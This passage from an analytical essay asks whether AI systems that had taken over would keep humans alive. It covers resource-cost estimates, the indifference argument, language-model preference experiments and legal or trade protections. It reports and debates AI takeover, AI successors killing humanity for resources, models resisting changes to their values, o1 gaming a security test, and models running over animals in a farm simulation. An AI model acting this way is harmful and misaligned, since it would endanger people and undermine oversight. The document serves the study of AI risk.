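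A patient successor would lose much more from a month's delay than from giving up sunlight for ever. If the reachable galaxies resemble the Milky Way, which has about 250 billion stars, they contain around 10²¹ stars. Leaving the Sun untouched for ever would therefore reduce the final total by about one part in 10²¹, some ten billion times less than a month's delay would. Sunlight matters to such a successor mainly because it speeds up the launch, but giving up a small share would slow the launch only slightly. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a complete swarm could power probes to every galaxy within reach in about six hours. A swarm that gave up 0.7 per cent of its light to a ring would need less than three minutes more.

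Probe speed would matter far more than a delay of a month or two. In the same calculations, cutting it from 99 to 80 per cent of the speed of light reduces the number of reachable galaxies from 4.1 billion to about 760 million. A successor that cared only about reaching galaxies would wait years for a faster probe.

### Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates

In a reply to Soares's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. He thought that keeping Earth liveable would slow expansion by "more like a month than a year", and that pollution from rapid industrialisation was a much more important threat than a swarm around the Sun. He gave no derivation, but his figures fit Ord's rate. At that rate, a loss of a billionth corresponds to a delay of five years and a loss of a trillionth to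 a delay of less than two days, so a month and a year both fall within his range.

Christiano also considered the energy stored in living things. Soares had suggested, from memory, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as the sunlight it receives in a day. If that figure held for the whole planet, all life on Earth would supply as much energy as the Sun gives out in less than half a millisecond. An industry that already ran on all of Earth's sunlight would gain ten days at most. Christiano called this gain a rounding error compared with the delay from keeping Earth liveable.

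Successors might also need to monitor humans. Soares argued that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to prevent it. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman, who also works on AI risk, replied that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with people's bodies. Even if the guards for each person used ten times as much power as that person's body, guards and humans together would need about nine terawatts, half of what humanity uses today. Successors with an established industry could probably sustain this monitoring, though it could be a real burden on weak AI systems that had only just taken power.

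In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that keeping physical humans alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He also thinks that preventing catastrophic damage to Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of all the resources the AIs could eventually reach.

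Keeping people in shelters while industry boiled the oceans would take fewer resources, though Greenblatt doesn't estimate how many. The allowance of 100 kilowatts per person would cover lamps for growing food, and in total it came to two trillionths of the Sun's output. The time needed to build shelters for eight billion people before the surface became uninhabitable might be a larger burden than the energy. Successors could save time by sheltering fewer people, which would preserve the species but let most people die.

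Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans only as uploads would take around a trillionth of the successors' resources, and possibly less. Storage would take almost no material. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest 100 terabytes for the connections in one brain and describe diamond memory that could hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram. At that density, eight billion brains would fit into about 130 grams of diamond. Running the uploads would take more resources, but a living brain uses only about 20 watts, so computers as efficient as brains could run all of them on 160 gigawatts. The resources needed to scan everyone are harder to estimate, because nobody knows how to do it. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would object to it on reflection, so the option that uses the fewest resources might not keep everyone alive even by his definition.

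Both men present their numbers as guesses. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort, and Christiano said he had not thought about the subject much. Ord's rate somewhat supports the link between a delay and a lost share of the universe. The length of the delay is much less well supported, because neither man models how fast industry would grow on Earth or in space.

### When the cost stops being small

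Some of the assumptions matter less than they seem to. Ord's calculation depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. If it doesn't, waiting might put fewer galaxies out of reach, or none. Travel between galaxies might also be impossible. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that ten times more large dust particles than they assumed would make it difficult to leave the local group of galaxies. But even a successor confined to the solar system would lose only about one part in five billion from a year's delay, because the Sun will shine for another five billion years. Earth's permanent share of sunlight would matter more to that successor, giving it a reason to use lamps or steered mirrors rather than a ring.

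The result depends much more on how patient the successor is. A patient successor cares about the total resources it ends up with and hardly minds when they arrive. An impatient one values resources less the later they come, as people do when they prefer money now to the same sum next year. Greenblatt suggests that a very small concern for humans would no longer be enough to keep them alive if the AI judged that a month's delay would lose it more than about a millionth of the resources' value.

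This threshold is easy to cross. A successor that discounts resources by a millionth each month would take about 58,000 years to halve their value, which is extremely patient by human standards. An economist who discounts the future at 3 per cent a year discounts it by about 0.25 per cent a month, 2,500 times the threshold. To a successor with that discount rate, a month's delay would seem to lose about 150 million times as much value as it does to one that only counts galaxies. Even a patient successor could have a similar reason to hurry if it were racing a rival, since a month's lead might decide who got most of the resources.

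Of these arrangements, preserving Earth would set an impatient successor back the most, because it requires holding back industry when it could be growing fastest. Moving people into shelters or uploading them would let industry take over the surface sooner, unless building the shelters or scanning the people took months. An impatient successor with a slight preference for human survival might therefore keep some people in a habitat or as software, but still destroy Earth.

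## Would successors pay a small cost to keep humans alive?

A patient successor with a secure hold on power could keep humans alive using somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, but it would still need a reason to do so. A small motivation, meaning enough concern for human survival to give up that share, would be sufficient. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that an indifferent successor, one that gives no weight at all to whether humans live, would kill everyone. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt largely accept this, but they think complete indifference is much less likely than Soares and Yudkowsky suppose.

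### The argument from indifference

Soares made the argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023, and Yudkowsky restated part of it in his 2024 essay for MIRI. Taken together, their versions have five premises:

1. The successors hold effectively all power, so humans can't stop them.
2. They have aims that more energy and matter would always serve at least slightly better.
3. Earth's share of energy and matter is worth more to them than the effort of taking it.
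4. Humans can't offer them anything worth more than the resources that humans use.
5. They give no weight to whether humans live, and nobody else rewards them for sparing humans.

If all five hold, the successors take Earth's energy and matter and humans die, though no successor wished them any harm.

A common objection to the third premise is that the Sun and the asteroids hold far more resources than Earth does. Soares replies that an AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect.

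Yudkowsky was replying to effective accelerationists who say that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compared Earth's tiny share of the Sun's light with $77.18 out of the $170 billion that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, then owned. Arnault would never miss $77.18, but that doesn't lead him to send it to people. Yudkowsky grants that Arnault might spend the money on something he wanted, and says the analogy is only meant to show that the decision depends on what he wants and hardly at all on his wealth. Random generosity wouldn't help humans much either, because Arnault's whole fortune would cover only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

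The second premise needs support too, because a successor content with a few gigawatts would have no use for Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky's main reason is commercial. If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and he thinks training on hard problems produces persistence. His example is OpenAI's 2024 model o1, which had to break into a program during a security test, but the program had failed to start. o1 found a flaw in the test setup, started the program itself and made it output the answer. Yudkowsky also argues that an AI with a hundred aims would probably have at least one that a little more energy could always advance. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt adds that if several AIs hold power, only some of them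 need to want rapid expansion for it to happen, unless the rest fight them or they all agree to hold back.

The argument is valid and defeats the claim Yudkowsky was attacking, but it assumes that AIs would be indifferent to humans. Soares acknowledged this in the discussion under his essay, where he said that the case for everybody's death also needs an argument that AIs won't care about humans, and he only sketched one. In his view, making a very capable AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts when it reflects on its values, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". (Alignment is the work of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend.) He also said he wasn't claiming with high confidence that humans would get no future at all, and mentioned an asteroid turned into a computer and an alien zoo as possibilities.

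### Why a tiny preference could be enough

In the same discussion, Christiano replied that when the cost is this low, even a very weak preference outweighs it. The world economy produces around $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of its output is $100 and a billionth is $100,000. Christiano thinks most human societies would spend far more than $100 a year on many things they care little about, such as treating fictional characters well, helping aliens, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

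Christiano expects the preferences of AIs to be messy as well. Humanity would have created the successors and interacted with them, and would at first have seemed an important actor in their world. He sees many ways an AI might come to care slightly about such a civilisation, and knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let us confidently rule them out. He could imagine putting the chance of some concern as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10 per cent.

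Yudkowsky asks why it would matter that people need so little of the solar system's energy if developers could make a superintelligence care about humanity. One answer, based on Christiano's argument, is that successors need less concern for humans if keeping them alive takes fewer resources. Successors would have to be devoted to humans to give up half of everything they had, but slight concern might be enough if they had to give up only a billionth. This works only if concern comes in degrees, which is where the two sides disagree. Christiano thinks an AI that its developers failed to align could still have a faint version of the concern they intended, while Soares thinks it probably wouldn't have even that.

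If slight concern is enough for an AI to spare humans, slight dislike could be enough for it to kill them. Greenblatt considers active hostility unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its values would probably end up with preferences less specific than a wish about the particular people now alive. That is reasonable, but it also weakens the case for concern, because the same reflection could remove an AI's fondness for those people.

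Christiano thinks humans could still be wiped out even if AI systems had a small motivation to keep them alive. AI systems at war with one another, or weak ones in the middle of a takeover, might be unable to spare the resources. Others might want to use Earth for something else, such as a giant data centre. He thinks each of these is more likely to cause human extinction than indifference is.

### Slight caring and slight spending

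Critics of Greenblatt's notes have objected that caring slightly about something is different from spending a slight share of one's resources on it. If peaches and apples sell for the same price, a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will buy only peaches, rather than fill one per cent of the basket with apples. Similarly, a successor could sincerely prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, yet never spend resources on humans when those resources could go to something it liked more.

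Suppose a successor's satisfaction rises by s for each star it controls and by h if humans live. It spares humans only if h is greater than s times the number of stars it gives up. Otherwise, the objection succeeds. A month's delay loses about 17 trillionths of the reachable galaxies, or about 17 billion stars if those galaxies resemble the Milky Way. The successor would therefore have to value each living person at more than two stars, which is a strong attachment even though the sacrifice is a tiny share of its resources.

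Even a short delay to an AI's expansion can outweigh the value it places on human lives, which is easy to overlook. A reader commenting on the notes at Redwood Research supposed that an AI would slow its expansion slightly to avoid killing people if it counted each human death as a loss of one unit and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. On those numbers, eight billion people are worth only eight million stars, so the AI would give up the Sun to save them but would tolerate a delay of only about 20 minutes.

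The result changes if each additional star matters less to the successor than the one before. Suppose its satisfaction rises with the natural logarithm of its resources. Giving up a small share f of them then lowers its satisfaction by about f, however much it has. If human survival adds h to its satisfaction, the successor spares humans whenever h is greater than f. If sparing them takes a billionth of its resources, human survival needs to matter only a billionth as much to it as multiplying its resources by about 2.7.

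Greenblatt replies that by "a small motivation" he means being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources in the decisions that actually come up, which he thinks is a natural way to care slightly. He didn't mean a preference so faint that gaining galaxies could outweigh it. He concedes that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the humans who happened to be using some of it. But he points out that people aren't like that. Even fairly strict utilitarians, who judge actions by their total benefit, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

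A successor might give up a small share of its resources to keep humans alive, but only if it has certain motives. It might value each additional star less than the last, or it might follow something like a rule against killing, which doesn't depend on how many stars are at stake. People who refuse to murder a relative for an inheritance don't first calculate what share of their wealth refusing will cost them. Whether AI systems would have motives like these depends on how training shapes them, not on how few resources humans need.

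Greenblatt guesses there is an 85 per cent chance that successors would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, whether from their own concern or from other civilisations' offers. If they did, he sees about a 20 per cent chance that it would still fail to save people from industrial expansion, because of impatience, races between AIs or error. That leaves a roughly 70 per cent chance that the motivation exists and is enough. The reader with the numerical example put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and allowed only about 1 per cent for concern that an AI acquired in training. Neither derived these figures from data. Their estimates differ mostly because they disagree about how readily training produces concern for people.

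Greenblatt takes the possibility of error seriously because human organisations almost never attend well to extremely small priorities that need few resources. A firm may want to save a rare orchid on a building site, yet nobody tells the bulldozer driver. Greenblatt thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might handle such priorities better.

### Altered and replica humans

A successor might care about something that resembles humans without caring about the people who exist. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he doesn't count an improved imitation of humanity as survival. He compares such an AI to people who protect the environment but who, given the power, might redesign nature to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own taste. A successor that redesigned humanity in the same way could leave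 nobody whom people today would recognise.

Suppose training gives an AI a liking for human approval. A less capable system can satisfy it only by helping real people, who then thank it. A superintelligence could instead create simple simulated people who express constant delight. They would need much less energy than real people, who also disagree with one another and sometimes complain. If the successor devoted a billionth of its resources to approval, it could use that whole share for simulations and would not need real people. The reader who doubted Greenblatt expects nearly all leftover concern for humans to end this way.

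An AI might also have many weak preferences about Earth that conflict with one another. It could have a slight wish to preserve the planet and an equally slight wish to make it more beautiful, or to cover it with some other kind of intelligent life. Moving people into shelters would let the AI keep them alive while using the planet for something else, but it would not resolve conflicting preferences about what humans should be like.

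If an AI respected beings who already exist, it couldn't satisfy that value by replacing humans with replicas, because the value concerns particular individuals and not a type of thing worth having around. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a reader suggests that AI systems loosely shaped by human culture may acquire a habit of not trampling on creatures that can be wronged. Such a value would give an AI no reason to create humans if there were none, but it would give the AI a reason to leave existing humans alone, along with any intelligent octopuses.

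The commenter also argues that respect of this kind could outlast the AIs that first had it. If those AIs built more powerful successors and knew how to align them, they would not want the new systems to override their scruples. The commenter accepts that this argument depends on the first AIs having such scruples. It also requires them to solve an alignment problem that humans, in this scenario, had failed to solve.

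### Where concern might come from

The most ordinary reason a successor might care about humans is its training. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on enormous amounts of human writing, much of which treats human life as valuable. They then train them further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. It would be surprising if none of this affected how the models treat humans. But learning a lot about humans doesn't guarantee that an AI will be kind to them. Greenblatt lists the salience of humans in training as a reason an AI might want to do something to them that amounted to killing them.

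Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. If it is true, intelligence alone won't make a successor kind. But some goals may still be more likely than others, because AI developers don't pick minds at random from all possible ones. Christiano's argument requires only that their methods often leave an AI with some concern for humans. That could be true even if the same methods fail to produce an AI that accepts human control.

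Others hope that AIs will keep humans alive out of curiosity. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his early work on neural networks, has argued for years that advanced AIs would be fascinated by life and by their own origins, and so would want to protect humans, at least until they understood them fully. When Elon Musk launched his company xAI in 2023, he similarly said that a maximally curious AI would favour humanity because a world with humans is more interesting than one without them.

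Schmidhuber's qualification is serious because a superintelligence might learn everything it wanted to know about people quite quickly. It wouldn't need to keep eight billion people for study, and detailed recordings might do instead of living people. It might also experiment on people, just as a researcher who finds mice fascinating may breed them, alter their genes and dissect them. At most, curiosity would give it a reason to keep some humans, or something derived from them, for a time.

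At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed deliberately giving AI systems something like maternal instincts so that they would care about humans. He argued that a baby's control over its mother is the only good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and that evolution achieved this by making mothers care. He added that caring AIs would mostly keep the instinct even if they could remove it, because they wouldn't want people to die.

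If Hinton's plan succeeded, the fifth premise of the indifference argument would be false. A mother's love might also be strong enough to protect people during a war between AIs or a takeover, when a small motivation would not be. A mother also loves a particular child and wouldn't exchange that child for a more contented replica. But Hinton said he didn't know how to carry out the plan technically. Soares agrees that people would be safe with an AI that cared about them and enjoyed having them around more than whatever it could make from their atoms, but he regards producing such an AI as the unsolved problem.

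### Evidence from current language models

Researchers can test whether existing models show any stable concern for human life, though they can't test a successor. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred, requiring the answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ. The chance of preferring x to y is Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A good fit means that a single ranking explains most of the answers. The fit was better for larger models, and among the largest, fewer than one per cent of sampled triples were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x.

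The researchers compared different goods, such as lives in different countries, by fitting a curve of the form U(N) = a × ln(N) + b to the value of N units of each. Setting two curves equal gives an exchange rate. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as highly as ten in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain people.

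These results are less worrying for human survival than they sound, though they alarmed many readers. A successor that valued a person at a thousandth of its own wellbeing would be very selfish but far from indifferent. The logarithmic curve is mildly encouraging, because with such diminishing returns a small motivation to keep humans alive is enough. However, the researchers fitted the curve to hypothetical quantities of one good at a time, which tells us very little about how an AI would weigh the last few of four billion galaxies.

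The exchange rates also depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o compared countries again, this time on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. It chose the midpoint for every pair, so all lives came out equal. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, a ranking of nationalities reappeared. Mazeika later reported that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to one. The test with the neutral option didn't compare humans with AIs, so it doesn't challenge the finding about GPT-4o's own wellbeing.

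Models' answers also depend on the task in which a question is asked. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put similar choices to five models, either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad ordering of 50 outcomes hardly changed, but for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. Rankings within human life and self-preservation were among the least stable. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur when it was writing a school essay, but for none of them in the news, Reddit and neutral settings.

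Models may also state preferences that don't motivate them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven models ranked outcomes consistently, including many about saving the lives of particular groups. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked one only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better work in 76.8 per cent of comparisons. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites other research in which models' behaviour often didn't match the values they reported.

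The experiment closest to the successors' choice concerns animals. In *HarvestBench*, by Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026), nine language models drive tractors on a simulated farm to harvest as much corn as they can. When an animal blocks the way, the tractor stops and the model must choose between driving over it, which carries no penalty, and going round it, which usually takes two units of fuel. A tractor in the sample game starts with 208 units, so sparing one animal takes about one per cent of its fuel. That is about ten million times the share that a successor might have to devote to humans, but the sacrifice is still close to nominal because the tractors never ran out of fuel.

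In one version of the instructions, the researchers told the models that they would be scored partly on acting as a moral agent, but did not mention animals. With these instructions, five of the six reasoning models compared drove over fewer than 6 per cent of the animals they met. When the researchers removed the moral criterion, all six drove over more than 84 per cent. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 0.4 per cent to 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had reasoned under the first instructions that a pig was a living creature, now described it as "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free".

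Even the effect of the moral instruction was easily weakened. Adding four lines about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 killed animals from about 3 to 18 per cent. The same model's rate also rose from 17 to 39 per cent as the fuel needed to go round the animals increased from one unit to eight. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which Brazilek and colleagues take as a sign that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property.

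This is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's point about Arnault, since without a reason to care, the models mostly wouldn't accept even a trivial loss. But it is weak evidence about how AI systems would treat people. Human writing is full of people killing animals for convenience, and developers work much harder to stop models from harming humans than from harming animals. Many of the models also described the task as a game, so they may have treated the animals as game pieces.

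None of these tests could detect a motivation as weak as one part in a billion, and none gave a model real power over anyone. They are still evidence against uniform indifference, because models don't answer as if human lives had no value. They are also evidence against a settled concern for humans that governs models' behaviour whatever their instructions. The second finding matters more for succession, because successors in control wouldn't take instructions from anyone, and the concern that today's models show may depend on someone asking for it.

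Far more capable systems could differ in either direction. Developers may train them by other methods, and they may revise their values after thinking about them, as Soares expects. Mazeika and colleagues report mixed trends with size. Larger models ranked outcomes in which AIs gain power by force lower than smaller models did, which is reassuring, but they were also more opposed to future changes in their own values. If successors shared that opposition and acted on it, they would tend to keep whatever level of concern for humans they had when they took control, even if it was zero.

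## Could trade, property or law protect humans who no longer hold power?

AI successors that cared nothing for humans might still leave them alone if harming them brought no net benefit. People deal safely with shopkeepers and landlords who have no particular feelings for them, because both sides gain from the deal and courts punish theft. Some economists, lawyers and philosophers hope that humans could live among far more capable AI systems on similar terms.

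### Trading with someone who is better at everything

The economic argument starts from comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo explained in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
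| Hours to make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours to get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both hotdogs and buns, but its lead is bigger in buns. In the time each country takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hotdog. If Sylvania trades 15 hotdogs for 30 of Freedonia's buns, both countries still get 30 of each, but Freedonia works one hour less and Sylvania five hours less.

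Yudkowsky objects that this arithmetic assumes the workers stay alive, and workers have to eat. Suppose a Sylvanian works ten hours a day and lives on hotdogs in buns. Without trade, she can make six a day. If she makes only hotdogs and sells some of them for two buns each, she ends up with 6.7. If she needs five a day to survive, trade makes her life a little easier, but if she needs eight, she starves with or without it. A better price wouldn't save her. Freedonia would never pay more than 2.25 buns for a hotdog, because it could make its own for that, and even at that price she would get only 6.9.

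Ricardo's result guarantees that she does better by trading than by not trading, but she may still earn too little to live on. She will also earn too little if she needs only five a day but a machine can do her work for less than the price of five, because no employer who could use the machine would pay her enough to live on.

Trade with Sylvania saves Freedonia one hour in 26, but the Sylvanians also take up land. If taking over their fields would save Freedonia two hours, and conquest were easy, a selfish Freedonia would do better without them. Yudkowsky points to the Europeans who arrived in America, where the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to them than the land. AI successors would face the same choice about Earth's sunlight, and he thinks it would be odd if humans could use that sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could.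 In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

Something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s, and feeding them took roughly a quarter of its cropland. By 1960 it had about three million. A horse could still pull a plough as well as ever, and there must have been some job where it fell least far behind a tractor, but that job rarely earned enough to cover its feed. Owners bred fewer horses and sold many for slaughter.

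The number of American horses has since recovered to around seven million, mostly because people enjoy riding, showing and racing them. That is about a quarter as many as were once kept for work, and their owners still decide how many there are. The comparison is unfair to humans in one way, because horses never owned anything. People with enough shares in the companies that replaced their labor could pay for their own upkeep.

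### Living on property

The economist Robin Hanson, who defended something like Tegmark's libertarian utopia, thinks that property could support humans after their labour had lost its value. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares choosing what kind of robots to build with choosing a country to retire to. A retiree wants pleasant company, low prices and little crime, and doesn't much mind what the locals value. Hanson expects humans to be in a similar position once robots are vastly more capable than they are. Humans would have few skills to sell, but if the robots respected their property, a modest income in a very rich economy could buy a comfortable life.

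He adds in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that wages are now far above subsistence and interest rates have long been high, so modest savings could keep many descendants alive. At 5 per cent a year above inflation, $1,000 grows to about $131,000 in a century. Humans could live well on a tiny and shrinking share of the whole economy, as long as food and energy stayed affordable. But the poorer half of humanity now owns only about 2 per cent of the world's wealth, and people who owned nothing would need another source of income, such as Moravec's tax on robot companies.

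Successors also need a reason to respect the property of people who can't defend it. Hanson writes that humans could prosper if robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans. AIs that own property would want it to be secure, and under a shared law, attacking human owners might endanger their own holdings.

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs would put themselves at risk by seizing what humans own. Each member of a coalition that did so would have to wonder whether it might be next. Even an AI that kept its property would lose out, because others would stop working and investing, and there would be less to buy. Assadi wants people to give AIs property rights so that the AIs come to rely on the property system. He compares humans to the owners of Alaska, whose wealth the other 49 states could take by changing the constitution,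 but don't. That wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion, or some $3,000 for every other American.

### Salib and Goldstein's model

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, make the most detailed case for this approach in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They use game theory to argue that governments should let AI systems own property, make enforceable contracts and sue people who damage them. Their argument concerns AIs that have their own goals and about as much power as humanity.

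Under present law, such an AI belongs to a company, which would want to switch it off or retrain it if its goals turned out to be wrong. The police would support the company. The AI therefore has a reason to attack first, and humans, knowing this, have a reason to attack before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with invented payoffs, where "attack" means anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals.

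| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each they would get if both held back.

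A treaty wouldn't protect humans, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that humans could protect themselves by promising not to switch the AI off, since they could withdraw that promise whenever it suited them. They propose small bargains instead, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for some computing time. Courts can enforce a contract of that size, so both sides keep it, and each gets a payoff of 3.

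Each side gains only 3 from a trade, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that self-interest would then favour peace. They also cite evidence from human affairs, including a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

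The result is fragile even within the model, because mutual attack remains an equilibrium. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and think legal rights would help by showing the AI that humans intend to trade.

Impatience is a bigger problem than they allow. They suggest that if the players valued later gains less, peace would generally just take more trades to pay off. But if each trade counts for a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ). This exceeds 5,000 only if the players discount each successive trade by less than 0.06 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the total never passes 3,000, however many trades they make.

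Peace also depends on neither side knowing when trade will end. Suppose both know that human labour will become worthless to the AI on a certain date. Once fewer than 1,667 trades remain, the AI does better by attacking than by trading to the end. Humans can work this out and would want to attack slightly earlier, which gives the AI a reason to attack earlier still, and so on until peace collapses at the start. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result needs a game with no fixed end, so they have to argue that human labour could stay useful for a very long time.

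Their argument depends on which resource the AI is short of. They imagine an AI that is better than humans at every job and whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it might pay people to look after its machines, since people don't run on chips and it needs its computing time for finding primes. If it is short of energy, people use up what it needs, so its best course is to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

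Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful AI might escape an energy shortage by, for example, building fusion reactors. That could work for a while, but an AI can use energy and matter to make more chips, and the only reason to surround the Sun with solar collectors is to get more energy. Successors operating on that scale seem unlikely to have any use for human workers.

The risks of war offer humans some protection even without trade. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gives each of them more. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 99 per cent, it can expect 79.2 per cent from war, and humans can hope to keep at most 20.8 per cent in peace. If the AI is certain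 to win and war destroys nothing, it has no reason to leave humans anything.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AI rights would not protect humans if the first AIs considered for them are already so strong that they risk nothing by attacking and gain nothing from trade. "We are dead either way," they write. Successors with secure control of the future would probably be that strong, so AI rights may be more useful for preventing a takeover than for surviving one. Rights could even help cause a takeover if an AI used its earnings to become that strong. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence, but those rules would work only if human governments could enforce them.

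### Rules that leave humans out

Hanson and Assadi can reply that successors would keep property law for their own benefit, regardless of what humans had to offer. The most serious objection is that successors could respect one another's property and still take everything that humans own. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this objection in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that if you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he was a thief who might rob you.

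They also doubt that AIs would need to judge one another by how each treated humans. AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted to represent them. Humans couldn't join these arrangements, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. If one AI came to dominate the rest, it would have no equals to reassure by treating humans well.

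Whether an AI would fear being robbed next depends on why it thinks the robbers target humans. If the reason is that humans are biological, other AIs have no reason to worry. But if the robbers take from anyone too weak or out of date to resist, every AI that expects newer models to overtake it has a reason to object. Assadi's argument is therefore strongest for a world of many AIs with no clear line between weak and strong ones, in which the leading system expects to be obsolete in ten years. *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, lists retirement for AIs among its topics. An AI that hoped to retire might well want a rule that protected retired owners.

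But humans are easy to separate from AIs, and powerful groups have often used such distinctions to decide whose rights to protect. The American South before 1865 had courts, banks and secure contracts for free people, while the same courts treated millions of enslaved people as property. Alaska is a less reassuring example than Assadi suggests. The United States bought the territory from Russia in 1867 without consulting Alaska Natives. By 1900, Congress had given settlers legal ways to obtain title to land, but it settled Native land claims only in 1971, when oil companies needed clear title to build a pipeline. Alaska Natives received about an eighth of the land and nearly $1 billion, and lost their claim to the rest.

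Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city where, by law, mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. They predict that people would soon hold the real power, though they can't say how or when. Their argument is stronger for mice that govern than for mice that own a small field nobody much wants. Humans under AI successors might be closer to the second case, but they would still depend on nobody wanting what they own.

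### Losing protection without a takeover

AI successors might never need to break the law, because institutions can stop serving people while every rule stays in force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how this could happen even if AI improves slowly and no system tries to seize power.

Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Firms have to please people who have wages to spend, and a state funded by taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has seen a society without it.

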